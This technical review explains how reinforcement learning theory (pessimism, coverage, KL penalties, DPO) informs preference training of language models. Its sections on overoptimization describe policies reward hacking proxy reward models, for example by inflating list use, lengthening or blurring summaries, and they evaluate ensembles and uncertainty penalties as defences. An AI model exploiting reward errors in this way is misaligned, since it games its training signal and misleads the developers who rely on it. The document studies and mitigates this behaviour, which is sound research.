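# How reinforcement learning theory has shaped the alignment training of language models

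## The theory, and how language models are trained on preferences

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from numerical rewards for its actions. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that begins by switching the heater on and off at random and learns through trial and error to switch it on when the room is cold. Theorists study how much data a learner needs before it acts nearly as well as possible, and which rules for choosing actions need the least data. One of their answers, called pessimism, is that a learner with a fixed dataset should distrust high estimates of reward that rest on little evidence. Another, called optimism, is that a learner able to gather more data should test those estimates. Much of the theory also depends on whether the data came from the learner's own behaviour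 or someone else's.

Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on human preferences. Researchers have applied ideas from reinforcement learning theory to this training, but the theorems concern idealized learners, and training a network with billions of parameters meets few of their conditions exactly. An idea may therefore help for the reason given in the proof, help for some other reason, or not help at all, and it takes a little mathematics to tell which.

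### From comparisons to a reward model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that few developers stop there because good answers are expensive to write and, for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is no single correct text to copy. People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

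The running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset. Someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma; another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source, and the person prefers that answer. A preference dataset contains many such triples, each with a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe became the foundation for later ones, was trained on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, then 33,000 prompts with compared responses, then 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning.

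Theorists usually treat this as a contextual bandit, a problem named after slot machines. In each round, the learner sees a context, pulls one lever and receives one reward. Here the context is the prompt and the lever is the whole response. The language model is the policy, written π(y|x), which gives each response y a probability given the prompt x. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) defends treating the whole response as one action, even though the model writes it token by token, because the only "state" along the way is the text so far. Each new token changes that text in a fully predictable way, so nothing outside the model intervenes until the response is complete. The resulting action space is finite but enormous. The defence is weaker for a model that holds a conversation or uses tools, because the model receives outside input between actions, and a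 formulation with many steps fits better.

Next comes a model of the person doing the comparing. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x,y) and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

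When two responses have equal reward, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Because only the gap matters, comparisons can't reveal the absolute level of reward. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt would leave the predicted choices unchanged. The formula also rules out circular preferences, in which people favour A over B, B over C and C over A, and it uses a single reward scale for all annotators, even though they may disagree.

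To estimate the hidden reward, developers take a language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They do this by minimizing the average of −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) over the dataset. The result, called the reward model, can score any response to any prompt. Many of the method's problems start with its scores for kinds of response that nobody compared.

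### The objective, its optimum and DPO

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to score well on it while staying near where it started. The starting point is the reference policy, π_ref, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning. The objective is to maximize

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the expectation runs over prompts and over responses that π itself produces. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The number β sets the price of moving away. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual motives for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse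 onto a few high-scoring answers. Whether that makes the penalty a form of pessimism is a matter of dispute.

This objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, solve this formula for r and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_β). Only the KL term depends on π, and it is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_β. So the ideal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. Take a prompt with two possible responses, one with reference probability 90% and reward 0, the other with 10% and reward 1. At β = 1 the better response rises to 23%, at β = 0.5 to 45%, and at β = 0.1 to more than 99.9%. A response that the reference policy never gives stays at zero whatever its reward.

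Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible response. The older route therefore approaches the optimum by trial and error. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization, which has theoretical roots of its own) nudges the policy towards the ones that scored well. Rafailov and colleagues found a shortcut, direct preference optimization or DPO, and the derivation takes three lines:

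1. Rearrange the optimum to express reward through the policy: r(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).
2. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. It contains only a difference of rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel.
3. Fit the policy directly, by minimizing the average of −log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

DPO uses no separate reward model, and the policy need not generate text during training. Each step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger for pairs that the policy currently ranks incorrectly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue. The algebra proves that the two methods have the same optimum, but not that they produce the same policy from a finite set of comparisons,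 and Song and colleagues list several experiments in which they did not.

Papers differ in their notation. In *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) write the strength of the penalty as η instead of β, while others use η for 1/β. Xiong and colleagues analysed this penalized bandit both with a fixed dataset and with the chance to collect new comparisons, and recommended treating uncertainty in opposite ways in the two cases.

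### Pessimism and optimism

For example, suppose a learner must choose between option A, which has given an average reward of 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and option B, which has given an average reward of 1.0 over 2 trials. The error in each average has a width of roughly 1/√n after n trials.

| | Trials | Average | Error width | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
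| Option B | 2 | 1.0 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 1.71 |

If the data are fixed and the choice is final, the learner should compare lower bounds and take A, but if it can keep experimenting, it should compare upper bounds and try B, because it can correct a mistake. Suppose B's true average reward is 0.5. With average luck, B's upper bound drops below A's within about seventy more trials, and the experimenter goes back to A having lost little, whereas a learner that picked B from a fixed dataset can't switch.

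*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains what goes wrong when a learner picks the option with the highest average. If many options are all worth exactly zero, each estimated value is just noise, and the noise is larger for options with fewer trials. The highest estimate then very likely belongs to an option that appears only once or twice in the dataset. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the learner uses the same data to estimate and to choose, so it tends to choose an option whose error is large and positive. The paper calls this a spurious correlation.

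Their remedy is to subtract from each estimate an amount Γ, which they call an uncertainty quantifier. With high probability, Γ must be at least as large as the actual error for every action in every state at once. Theorists of exploration had long added such a term as a bonus, and the pessimistic version subtracts it instead. In the bandit case, the learner chooses the option with the highest lower bound. That option's true value is at least its own lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best option, which is at most 2Γ below the best option's true value. So the learner loses at most twice the uncertainty about the best option, however little it knows about the others. If A is the better option in the table and the widths are valid, the loss is at most 0.06, and the large uncertainty about B does not raise that limit. For problems with many steps, Jin and colleagues prove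 the same bound with Γ added up along the path that the best policy would take.

They also prove that for one class of problems, those linear in known features, no method can do much better than pessimism in the worst case. This doesn't quite settle the case for pessimism, because other rules can have similar guarantees. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) proves that, in a bandit with a fixed number of trials per option, the greedy rule and even an optimistic one are also within a logarithmic factor of the best possible worst case. The table illustrates a likely reason. If B's true reward is 1.0, the pessimistic rule gives up 0.4, and a worst-case analysis has to include that possibility. The argument for pessimism therefore also needs the assumption that the dataset contains plenty of examples of the good actions. For language models this is reasonable, since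 the reference policy that writes the responses is already fairly good, but it remains an assumption about the data.

### Coverage

Theorists measure how good that bet is by coverage: how much probability the policy that produced the data gives to the responses that some other policy would produce. One common measure, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use throughout, is the coefficient

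C(π) = E_π[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

the average, over responses from π, of how many times likelier they are under π than under the reference policy. A policy identical to the reference has C = 1. One that always gives a response to which the reference policy assigns 10% has C = 10, and if the reference assigns it one in a million, C is a million. Low numbers mean good coverage. (The coefficient equals 1 plus twice the χ² divergence, another standard distance between distributions.)

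How much data a method needs depends on which policy's coefficient enters the bound. For a well-designed pessimistic method, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of a target policy grows like C(target)/ε², so the data need to cover only one good policy. For a method that just maximizes the estimated reward, the bound contains the largest coefficient of any policy it might consider, because a reward error on any of them can lead it to choose a worse policy. If the good policy has a coefficient of 10 and a bad one has a coefficient of a million, the two guarantees differ by a factor of 100,000 in data. Huang and colleagues call dependence on a single policy's coverage the gold standard for learning from fixed data, and they treat overoptimization, the decline in true quality under hard training, as the symptom of methods that fall short of it.

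*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 theorem by Rashidinejad and colleagues about a version of the coefficient that uses the worst ratio instead of the average. If that ratio is finite for the best policy, enough data will suffice. If it is infinite, as when the data completely miss something the best policy does, no algorithm is guaranteed to improve on the policy that produced the data. Another survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), describes coverage in a fixed dataset as "inherited, not constructed", unlike coverage in learning by experiment. It adds that the coefficient depends on the best policy, which is unknown, so practitioners can only estimate the coefficient by proxies.

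Covering every policy is very hard for text. Song and colleagues define global coverage as a cap on π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for all policies and all responses. Since a policy may put all its probability on one response, and the reference probabilities must sum to one, the cap can't be lower than the number of possible responses. For ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is about 10^47. They also define a weaker, local condition, which caps the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. The 10^47 figure overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a reward model generalizes from similar responses instead of learning about each one separately. For this reason, some proofs measure coverage of features instead of whole responses.

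Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, also define coverage in terms of sampling, as the average over prompts of one divided by the probability that a model gives an optimal response. This is the expected number of tries needed to get an optimal response, and it equals C(π) for a policy that gives only optimal responses, in the same proportions as the reference policy. It sets the scale of N in best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. If an optimal response takes ten tries on average, N must be some multiple of ten, provided the reward is the true one.

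### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

In practice the reward is an estimate. When a policy trains against it for long enough, the estimated score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses levels off and then falls. This is called overoptimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits specific errors in the estimate. Researchers had often seen it but seldom measured it, because tracking true quality means paying people to judge responses at every stage of training.

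Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labellers by replacing them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, whose scores they treated as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, once with PPO and once with best-of-N. They could measure the gold score throughout optimization without paying people to label more responses.

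The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the curve d(a − b·d) for best-of-N and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and the constants a and b depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b, after which further optimization lowers the gold score. They chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000 and found that it still held at N = 60,000, so it fits more than the data used to choose it. Bigger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from the training but peaked at almost the same value of d.

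Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to optimization moving the policy into regions where the proxy had no training data, which weakens the link between proxy and truth. They expected this effect but did not test it separately. If the proxy were just the truth plus independent noise, then under mild conditions harder selection would waste some effort on the noise but still slowly raise true quality. Option B has the same problem, because errors are largest where the data are thinnest and maximization favors large positive errors. Better data coverage limits the problem.

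The experiment used GPT-3 models, which are now old, and the paper acknowledges its limits. The gold model may miss the same things as the proxies trained on its labels, and the set-up leaves out the gap between what annotators choose and what people actually want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) has since reported the same decline for DPO and its relatives, which have no separate reward model to exploit, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

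Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons to measure how much the peak gold score rises with more data. The peak grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases only from about 2.5 at 600 comparisons to 3.6 at 300,000. (The plain logarithm fitted nearly as well.) They tested best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled responses but left policy training for later work. If the result carries over to policy training, collecting more comparisons of the same kind would reduce overoptimization only slowly, leaving considerable room for methods that use the data more carefully.

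### Four checks

The two-option example is easy because the learner can count trials. In language model training, the same long response hardly ever appears twice, so there is no count n to put under the square root, and every recipe that borrows from the theory needs a substitute for it. Four checks help establish how much of the theorem still applies after the substitution. A recipe that fails one may still be good, but its success can't be credited to the theorem.

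1. Does the recipe compute the quantity the theory uses? The proof by Jin and colleagues needs a penalty at least as large as the true error, everywhere at once. A recipe that subtracts some other number is pessimistic by analogy only. In their 2025 paper on overoptimization, Huang and colleagues complain that the general pessimistic algorithms of the theory can't run on language models without losing fidelity to the proofs or making unrealistic assumptions.

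2. Do the proof's assumptions roughly hold? Typical ones are that people choose as Bradley and Terry supposed, that the true reward is among those the model can represent, and that the data cover at least one good policy. Xiong and colleagues assume a reward that is linear in a known set of features. None of this is exactly true, and what matters is whether the argument still goes through when it is somewhat false.

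3. Does the predicted failure appear when someone removes the component? If uncertainty penalties prevent overoptimization, the same run without the penalty should overoptimize. This sounds elementary, but each method needs its own laborious tuning, and in their 2026 paper on policy optimization Huang and colleagues name this as a reason why the effect of any single change is hard to evaluate.

4. Does the gain come for the stated reason? A new method may score better because its responses are longer and the judge likes length, because it used more computation, or because it moved less far from the reference policy and so stopped short of the peak. A comparison at equal length, equal computation and equal KL divergence can exclude these. For a method based on uncertainty there is also a direct test, whether its uncertainty estimates are in fact higher on the responses that the reward model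 gets wrong.

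## Reward model ensembles and uncertainty penalties

The most common substitute for counting trials is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models for the same task and use how much their scores for a response differ as a measure of uncertainty. They expect the scores to be close for responses like those in the comparison data, because that data constrains all the models, and to differ more elsewhere.

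### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models into a single reward for training:

- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimization;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the number λ sets the price of disagreement.

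Suppose ten reward models score a response, and eight give it 2 while two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1, and the variance is 1.44. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean, with λ = 0.5, gives a penalized score of 0.68. If all ten models give a second response 1.2, the mean ranks the first response higher, while the minimum and the penalized score rank the second higher. But if all ten models wrongly give the first response 2, the variance is zero and all three rules return 2, so none of them corrects the error.

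The cautious rules also require the members' scores to be on a common scale, which ordinary reward model training doesn't provide because it depends only on the gaps between rewards. One of two otherwise identical members may therefore score every response to a prompt ten points higher, giving a variance of 25 even though both members assign the same gaps between responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

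### Two experiments

Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and most of the proxy reward models had only 44 million. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on the same data from 46,000 prompts and changed only the random seed, which sets the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the data. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators, which is often about that high.

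The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 samples per prompt. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single reward model's with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization in this range, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Since the mean also outperformed single reward models, a good part of the improvement probably came from averaging out the members' individual noise, which involves no pessimism.

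PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the late decline in the gold score but didn't remove it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) removed the rest with no visible loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large (β = 0.2), which lowered performance considerably. This fits the idea behind the method, since an uncertainty penalty penalizes only those departures from the reference policy on which the ensemble members' scores disagree, while a KL penalty penalizes them all.

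All five proxies started from the same pretrained network, however, and may have inherited the same flaws. Eisenstein and colleagues at Google tested this by pretraining T5 language models from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, again changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times on human preference data, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of 16 summaries. Two reward models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary 57% of the time, compared with only 40% for two from different runs.

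This extra diversity improved the results. When the largest reward models chose the best of 64 summaries, the choice beat an ordinary output of the supervised model 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble with five fine-tuning seeds, and 90.0% with an ensemble with five pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning with the middle-sized reward models and a weak KL penalty, the average scores from a larger evaluator were 1.43 for the single model, 1.56 for the fine-tuning ensemble, and 2.04 for the pretraining ensemble. With the smallest reward models, even the pretraining ensemble overoptimized, with its score falling from −0.34 to −0.82 when the KL penalty dropped from 0.03 to 0.01.

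The evaluator had learned from the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a general language model, PaLM 2, as a judge. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of ensembles but also revealed more overoptimization in the reinforcement learning runs. Pretraining is the most expensive stage of building a language model, so few developers could afford to repeat it five times to build a reward model ensemble.

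### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for specific errors that survived in their best ensembles, and found them in all three tasks. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After training against the ensemble, the share rose to roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. When the researchers trained for factual accuracy instead, summaries became short and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains little that can be wrong.

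In each case the members agreed that the change was an improvement. People had preferred slightly longer summaries in the comparison data, and every member learned this preference and extrapolated it to lengths that nobody had compared. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that ensembles are known to give reasonable estimates of uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected, but to underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from that data. They reached a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, probably in part because the data differed. Human annotators' mild preference for length is a pattern that all the members can learn, while randomly flipped labels contain no such pattern.

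Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a short calculation. Write each member's error as c + uᵢ, where c is common to all k members and the uᵢ are independent. Then

variance of the ensemble's average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,
expected disagreement = Var(u) · (k − 1)/k.

With ten members and equal variances for the shared error c and the individual errors u, Var(c) = Var(u) = 1, the average error has variance 1.1 and the expected disagreement is 0.9. If Var(c) rises to 4, the error variance rises to 4.1, but the disagreement stays at 0.9. Adding members doesn't help much. When errors have a correlation of 0.5, as in the first case, ten members reduce the variance only as much as 1.8 independent members would, and no number of members can reduce it more than two independent ones would.

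Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the members' scores can identify the error they share. Adding any function h of the response to the true quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves every score unchanged. For example, the scores can't show whether lists are good or all the members overrate them. To find the shared error, developers need outside information, such as fresh human judgments or an exact checker, or some further assumption about the structure of the errors.

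Logic can supply a little of that information. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) pairs each claim with its negation. If two models both accept a claim and both accept its negation, they share at least one error, because one of the two statements must be false. This gives a lower bound on shared error without labels, and the bound was above zero for most pairs of models. The method misses errors that the models make consistently, and overrating a writing style is likely to be one of these.

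Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, treat each reward model as an independent draw from a training procedure and average n of them. They assume that rewards are bounded and that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective. As n grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the developer had trained on the procedure's average reward model, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. The trained policy therefore approaches the ideal one if that average equals the true reward, but if the average overrates lists, enlarging the ensemble will not correct the policy's resulting bias toward lists.

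The theorem concerns the plain mean, so it supports averaging but doesn't address uncertainty penalties. Its rate also hides a large constant, which the paper bounds by exp(2R/β)/β for rewards no larger than R in size. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is nearly five billion, so the guarantee identifies the limit but is no practical guide to how many members to train. The exponential appears because the optimal policy weights responses by the exponential of reward divided by β. Overestimating one response's reward by 0.5 multiplies its weight by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.1, so even a small error shared across the ensemble can dominate when the KL penalty is weak. The paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

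### One formula behind the three rules

Coste and colleagues presented their rules as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity with distribution p, which the ensemble approximates by giving each member's score equal probability. An imaginary adversary may replace p with another distribution Q so as to lower the expected reward, but pays β · KL(Q ‖ p) for doing so. The reward used in training is the worst that the adversary can achieve:

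min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) } = −β log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ].

The solution has the same form as the optimal policy in the KL-penalized objective, but with the sign reversed. The adversary reweights each score r by exp(−r/β), which favours low scores. When β is very large, the adversary can hardly change the distribution, and the formula approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty for changing the distribution vanishes, and the formula approaches the minimum. If p is a normal distribution with variance σ², the result is exactly the mean minus σ²/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

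The table applies the formula to the ten models that scored the response 2 and −1, alongside the version that assumes a normal distribution.

| β | λ = 1/(2β) | Exact formula | Mean minus λ · variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 5 | −0.84 | −5.8 |

At β = 0.1 the variance penalty gives a score far below that of any member. A normal distribution with this variance has a long lower tail, which the adversary exploits even though no model in the ensemble scored the response below −1. The exact formula can never give a score below the lowest member's. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same split of eight against two, yet they recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles because the shape of a distribution is hard to estimate from a few scores. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical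 error of about 71%. A developer with a small ensemble and a small β therefore has no good option among these formulas.

The rule λ = 1/(2β) would also mean that developers no longer have to tune λ by hand. But Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in PPO runs, including one with a KL penalty of 0.01, for which the rule gives λ = 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ may be compensating for badly calibrated variances. They also acknowledge that the penalties for moving the policy and for moving the adversary are separate quantities, which they set equal for simplicity.

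Pessimism is not mathematically required. Hahami and colleagues show that a Bayesian treatment of the same uncertain reward yields +β log E[exp(r/β)], which gives a higher score when the models disagree. For the ten models at β = 0.1, it gives 1.98. They choose the minus sign to protect against reward hacking, just as Jin and colleagues chose pessimism for fixed data. With either sign, the formula uses only the distribution of the members' scores, so if all ten wrongly give a response 2, it returns 2 for every β.

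### Cheaper estimates of doubt

An ensemble of five large reward models takes five times the memory and computation of one. Several teams have reduced both by having the members share most of the network. One design trains several small scoring layers on top of a single network. Another trains several low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of extra weights that adjust a frozen model. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which adapters resisted reward hacking better than separate scoring layers did. The drawback of sharing is that members make more of the same errors when they share more of the network.

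In 2024, Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM), in which developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network and average their parameters to produce a single model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than any other reward model of its size, and it tends to be more reliable than its members on unfamiliar responses, because averaging cancels some of what each learned by accident. But it doesn't preserve the members' disagreement. If they split eight to two on a response, the merged model gives only one score, so developers can't use the split to calculate an uncertainty penalty. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading the distribution of scores for robustness. WARM also can't combine separately pretrained models, which provided the most valuable kind of diversity in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues, because their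 weights don't correspond to one another and the average is generally useless.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, dispense with the ensemble and return to something like counting. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers e, its last-layer embedding, and then takes a weighted sum of them as the score. The method measures how unfamiliar the embedding is:

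U(x,y) = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e ),

where M adds up e·eᵀ over all the responses in the comparison data, plus a small constant on the diagonal, and b sets the confidence level. If every embedding had length 1 and pointed in one of several perpendicular directions, and the diagonal constant were 1, U would equal b/√(1 + n) for a direction that appears n times in the data. This is almost the 1/√n of the two-option example, and of all the penalties described here it comes closest to the Γ of Jin and colleagues.

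Zhang and colleagues prove that U, plus a constant, bounds the reward model's error with high probability, provided the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition. Real networks are finite, and their embeddings may leave out something that people care about. The formula also doesn't match the data, because comparisons give information only about differences between responses, while M adds up the responses themselves. If both responses in every pair are long, M will indicate plenty of data on long responses, even though no comparison has tested whether length deserves any reward. The Bayesian method in *RewardUQ* avoids this problem by building its matrix from the differences.

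In a gold-model test with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, U rose as the gap between the proxy and gold scores widened. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less well on summaries, and adding two more models didn't help. The comparison equalizes total size, so the result partly reflects the weakness of smaller reward models. Zhang and colleagues then trained on human preferences and had GPT-4 and human labellers compare the results. Subtracting U from each response's reward won 50% of comparisons against ordinary PPO and lost 30% on summaries, and won 33.5% and lost 27% on dialogue. The rest were ties.

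Their full method, AdvPO, applies pessimism to the policy as a whole, using the single plausible reward function that gives the policy the lowest average reward. Penalizing each response separately is harsher, because it gives every response its worst plausible reward at once, and there may be no single plausible reward function that scores them all that low. AdvPO also compares the policy with a set of good reference responses. On summaries, it beat PPO by 75% to 18%, but the margin shrank to 55% against 39% when PPO received the same reference responses, so most of the apparent gain on this task came from those responses.

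Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range of scores for each response. They then use a technique called conformal prediction, widening the ranges until about 90% contain the true score in a held-out calibration set. A theorem guarantees the same coverage for new responses, whatever the distribution of the data, provided the new responses are exchangeable with the calibration set, which roughly means that they come from the same source. Training a policy is meant to change its responses, so it breaks this condition, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift may make the ranges unreliable.

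They propose using the ranges in GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores each response against the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. A wide range shrinks the response's score towards that average. Unlike pessimism, this raises the score of an uncertain response that is below average. In their experiments, the ranges identified the more predictable half of three fixed test sets slightly better than earlier methods did. Whether this prevents reward hacking in a training run remains to be tested.

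### Variance against the four checks

Ensemble variance measures something narrower than a confidence bound does. When members train on identical data and differ only in their random seeds, their variance measures how much the result depends on the seed, which can be very little even when data are scarce. In the two-option example, ten learners that average the same two trials of option B all estimate 1.0, so their variance is zero, while the error width is 0.71. Neural networks' predictions do spread out on unfamiliar inputs, because the data leave much of the network undetermined, but no theorem relates the size of the spread to the size of the error. Training each member on a different random resample of the data would come closer to a confidence bound, and some teams do this.

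Variance is also in the wrong units, because the Γ in the proof is a width in the same units as reward. With λ = 0.5, a variance penalty subtracts only 0.005 for a spread of 0.1 but subtracts 2 for a spread of 2, so it barely penalizes small uncertainties. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted the standard deviation in some runs, which corrects the units but doesn't address the cause of the spread.

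An ensemble can't detect when the proof's assumptions fail, because every member uses the Bradley-Terry model of human choice and learns from the same annotators. If annotators favor confident prose over correct prose, all the members will learn to do the same, and their scores will vary little.

The third check, removing the component to see whether the predicted failure appears, gives mixed results. Coste and colleagues tracked disagreement during PPO with noisy labels. When they trained on the plain mean, the variance grew about two and a half times, as expected if training pushed the policy toward responses that some members overrated. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%, and overoptimization was milder. With real human preferences, Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules. The largest pretraining ensemble won 90.0% of summary comparisons when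 it used the plain mean, 89.5% when it subtracted the standard deviation, and 88.3% when it took the minimum. Caution helped only with the smallest reward models, by about one point. With reasonably good reward models, most of the benefit in best-of-N came from averaging the scores of several different models, which pessimism theory doesn't explain.

The most direct evidence would be higher uncertainty on the responses that the reward model gets wrong. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving that found only a weak relation between an ensemble's uncertainty and its errors. The more recent *RewardUQ* compares four methods on networks of up to 32 billion parameters: ensembles of scoring layers, ensembles of adapters, random deactivation of parts of a network trained with DPO, and the Bayesian method. None was consistently best. The network's size and starting point mattered more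 than the method. Methods that keep the network frozen improved greatly when it had already been trained as a reward model, whereas most earlier work started from general-purpose models.

*RewardUQ* also reports good calibration, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. In the models examined closely, the predicted chance that a person prefers a response was off by less than 10 percentage points on average, and its upper and lower bounds by less than 1 point. The error for the bounds counts only violations, so very wide bounds would score well. It is also an average over many pairs from a fixed benchmark, and *RewardUQ* includes no reinforcement learning. A policy in training moves towards responses where the bounds fail, so an average error of 1 point does not usefully limit the error on the responses it ends up producing.

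## The KL penalty read as pessimism

Ensembles and embedding formulas estimate how uncertain a reward model is. The KL penalty in the standard training objective needs no such estimate. The responses compared to train the reward model usually come from the reference policy or one close to it, so distance from that policy might roughly indicate the reward model's uncertainty. If so, developers were using pessimism before theorists recommended it for language models.

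### A practical safeguard

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a given style and to summarize articles. They took the KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who had used it in 2017 to fine-tune a model on rewards based on music theory. Only one of the three reasons Ziegler and colleagues gave for the penalty relates to pessimism, namely that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. The other two are that it encourages varied output and that it was part of the style tasks themselves, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

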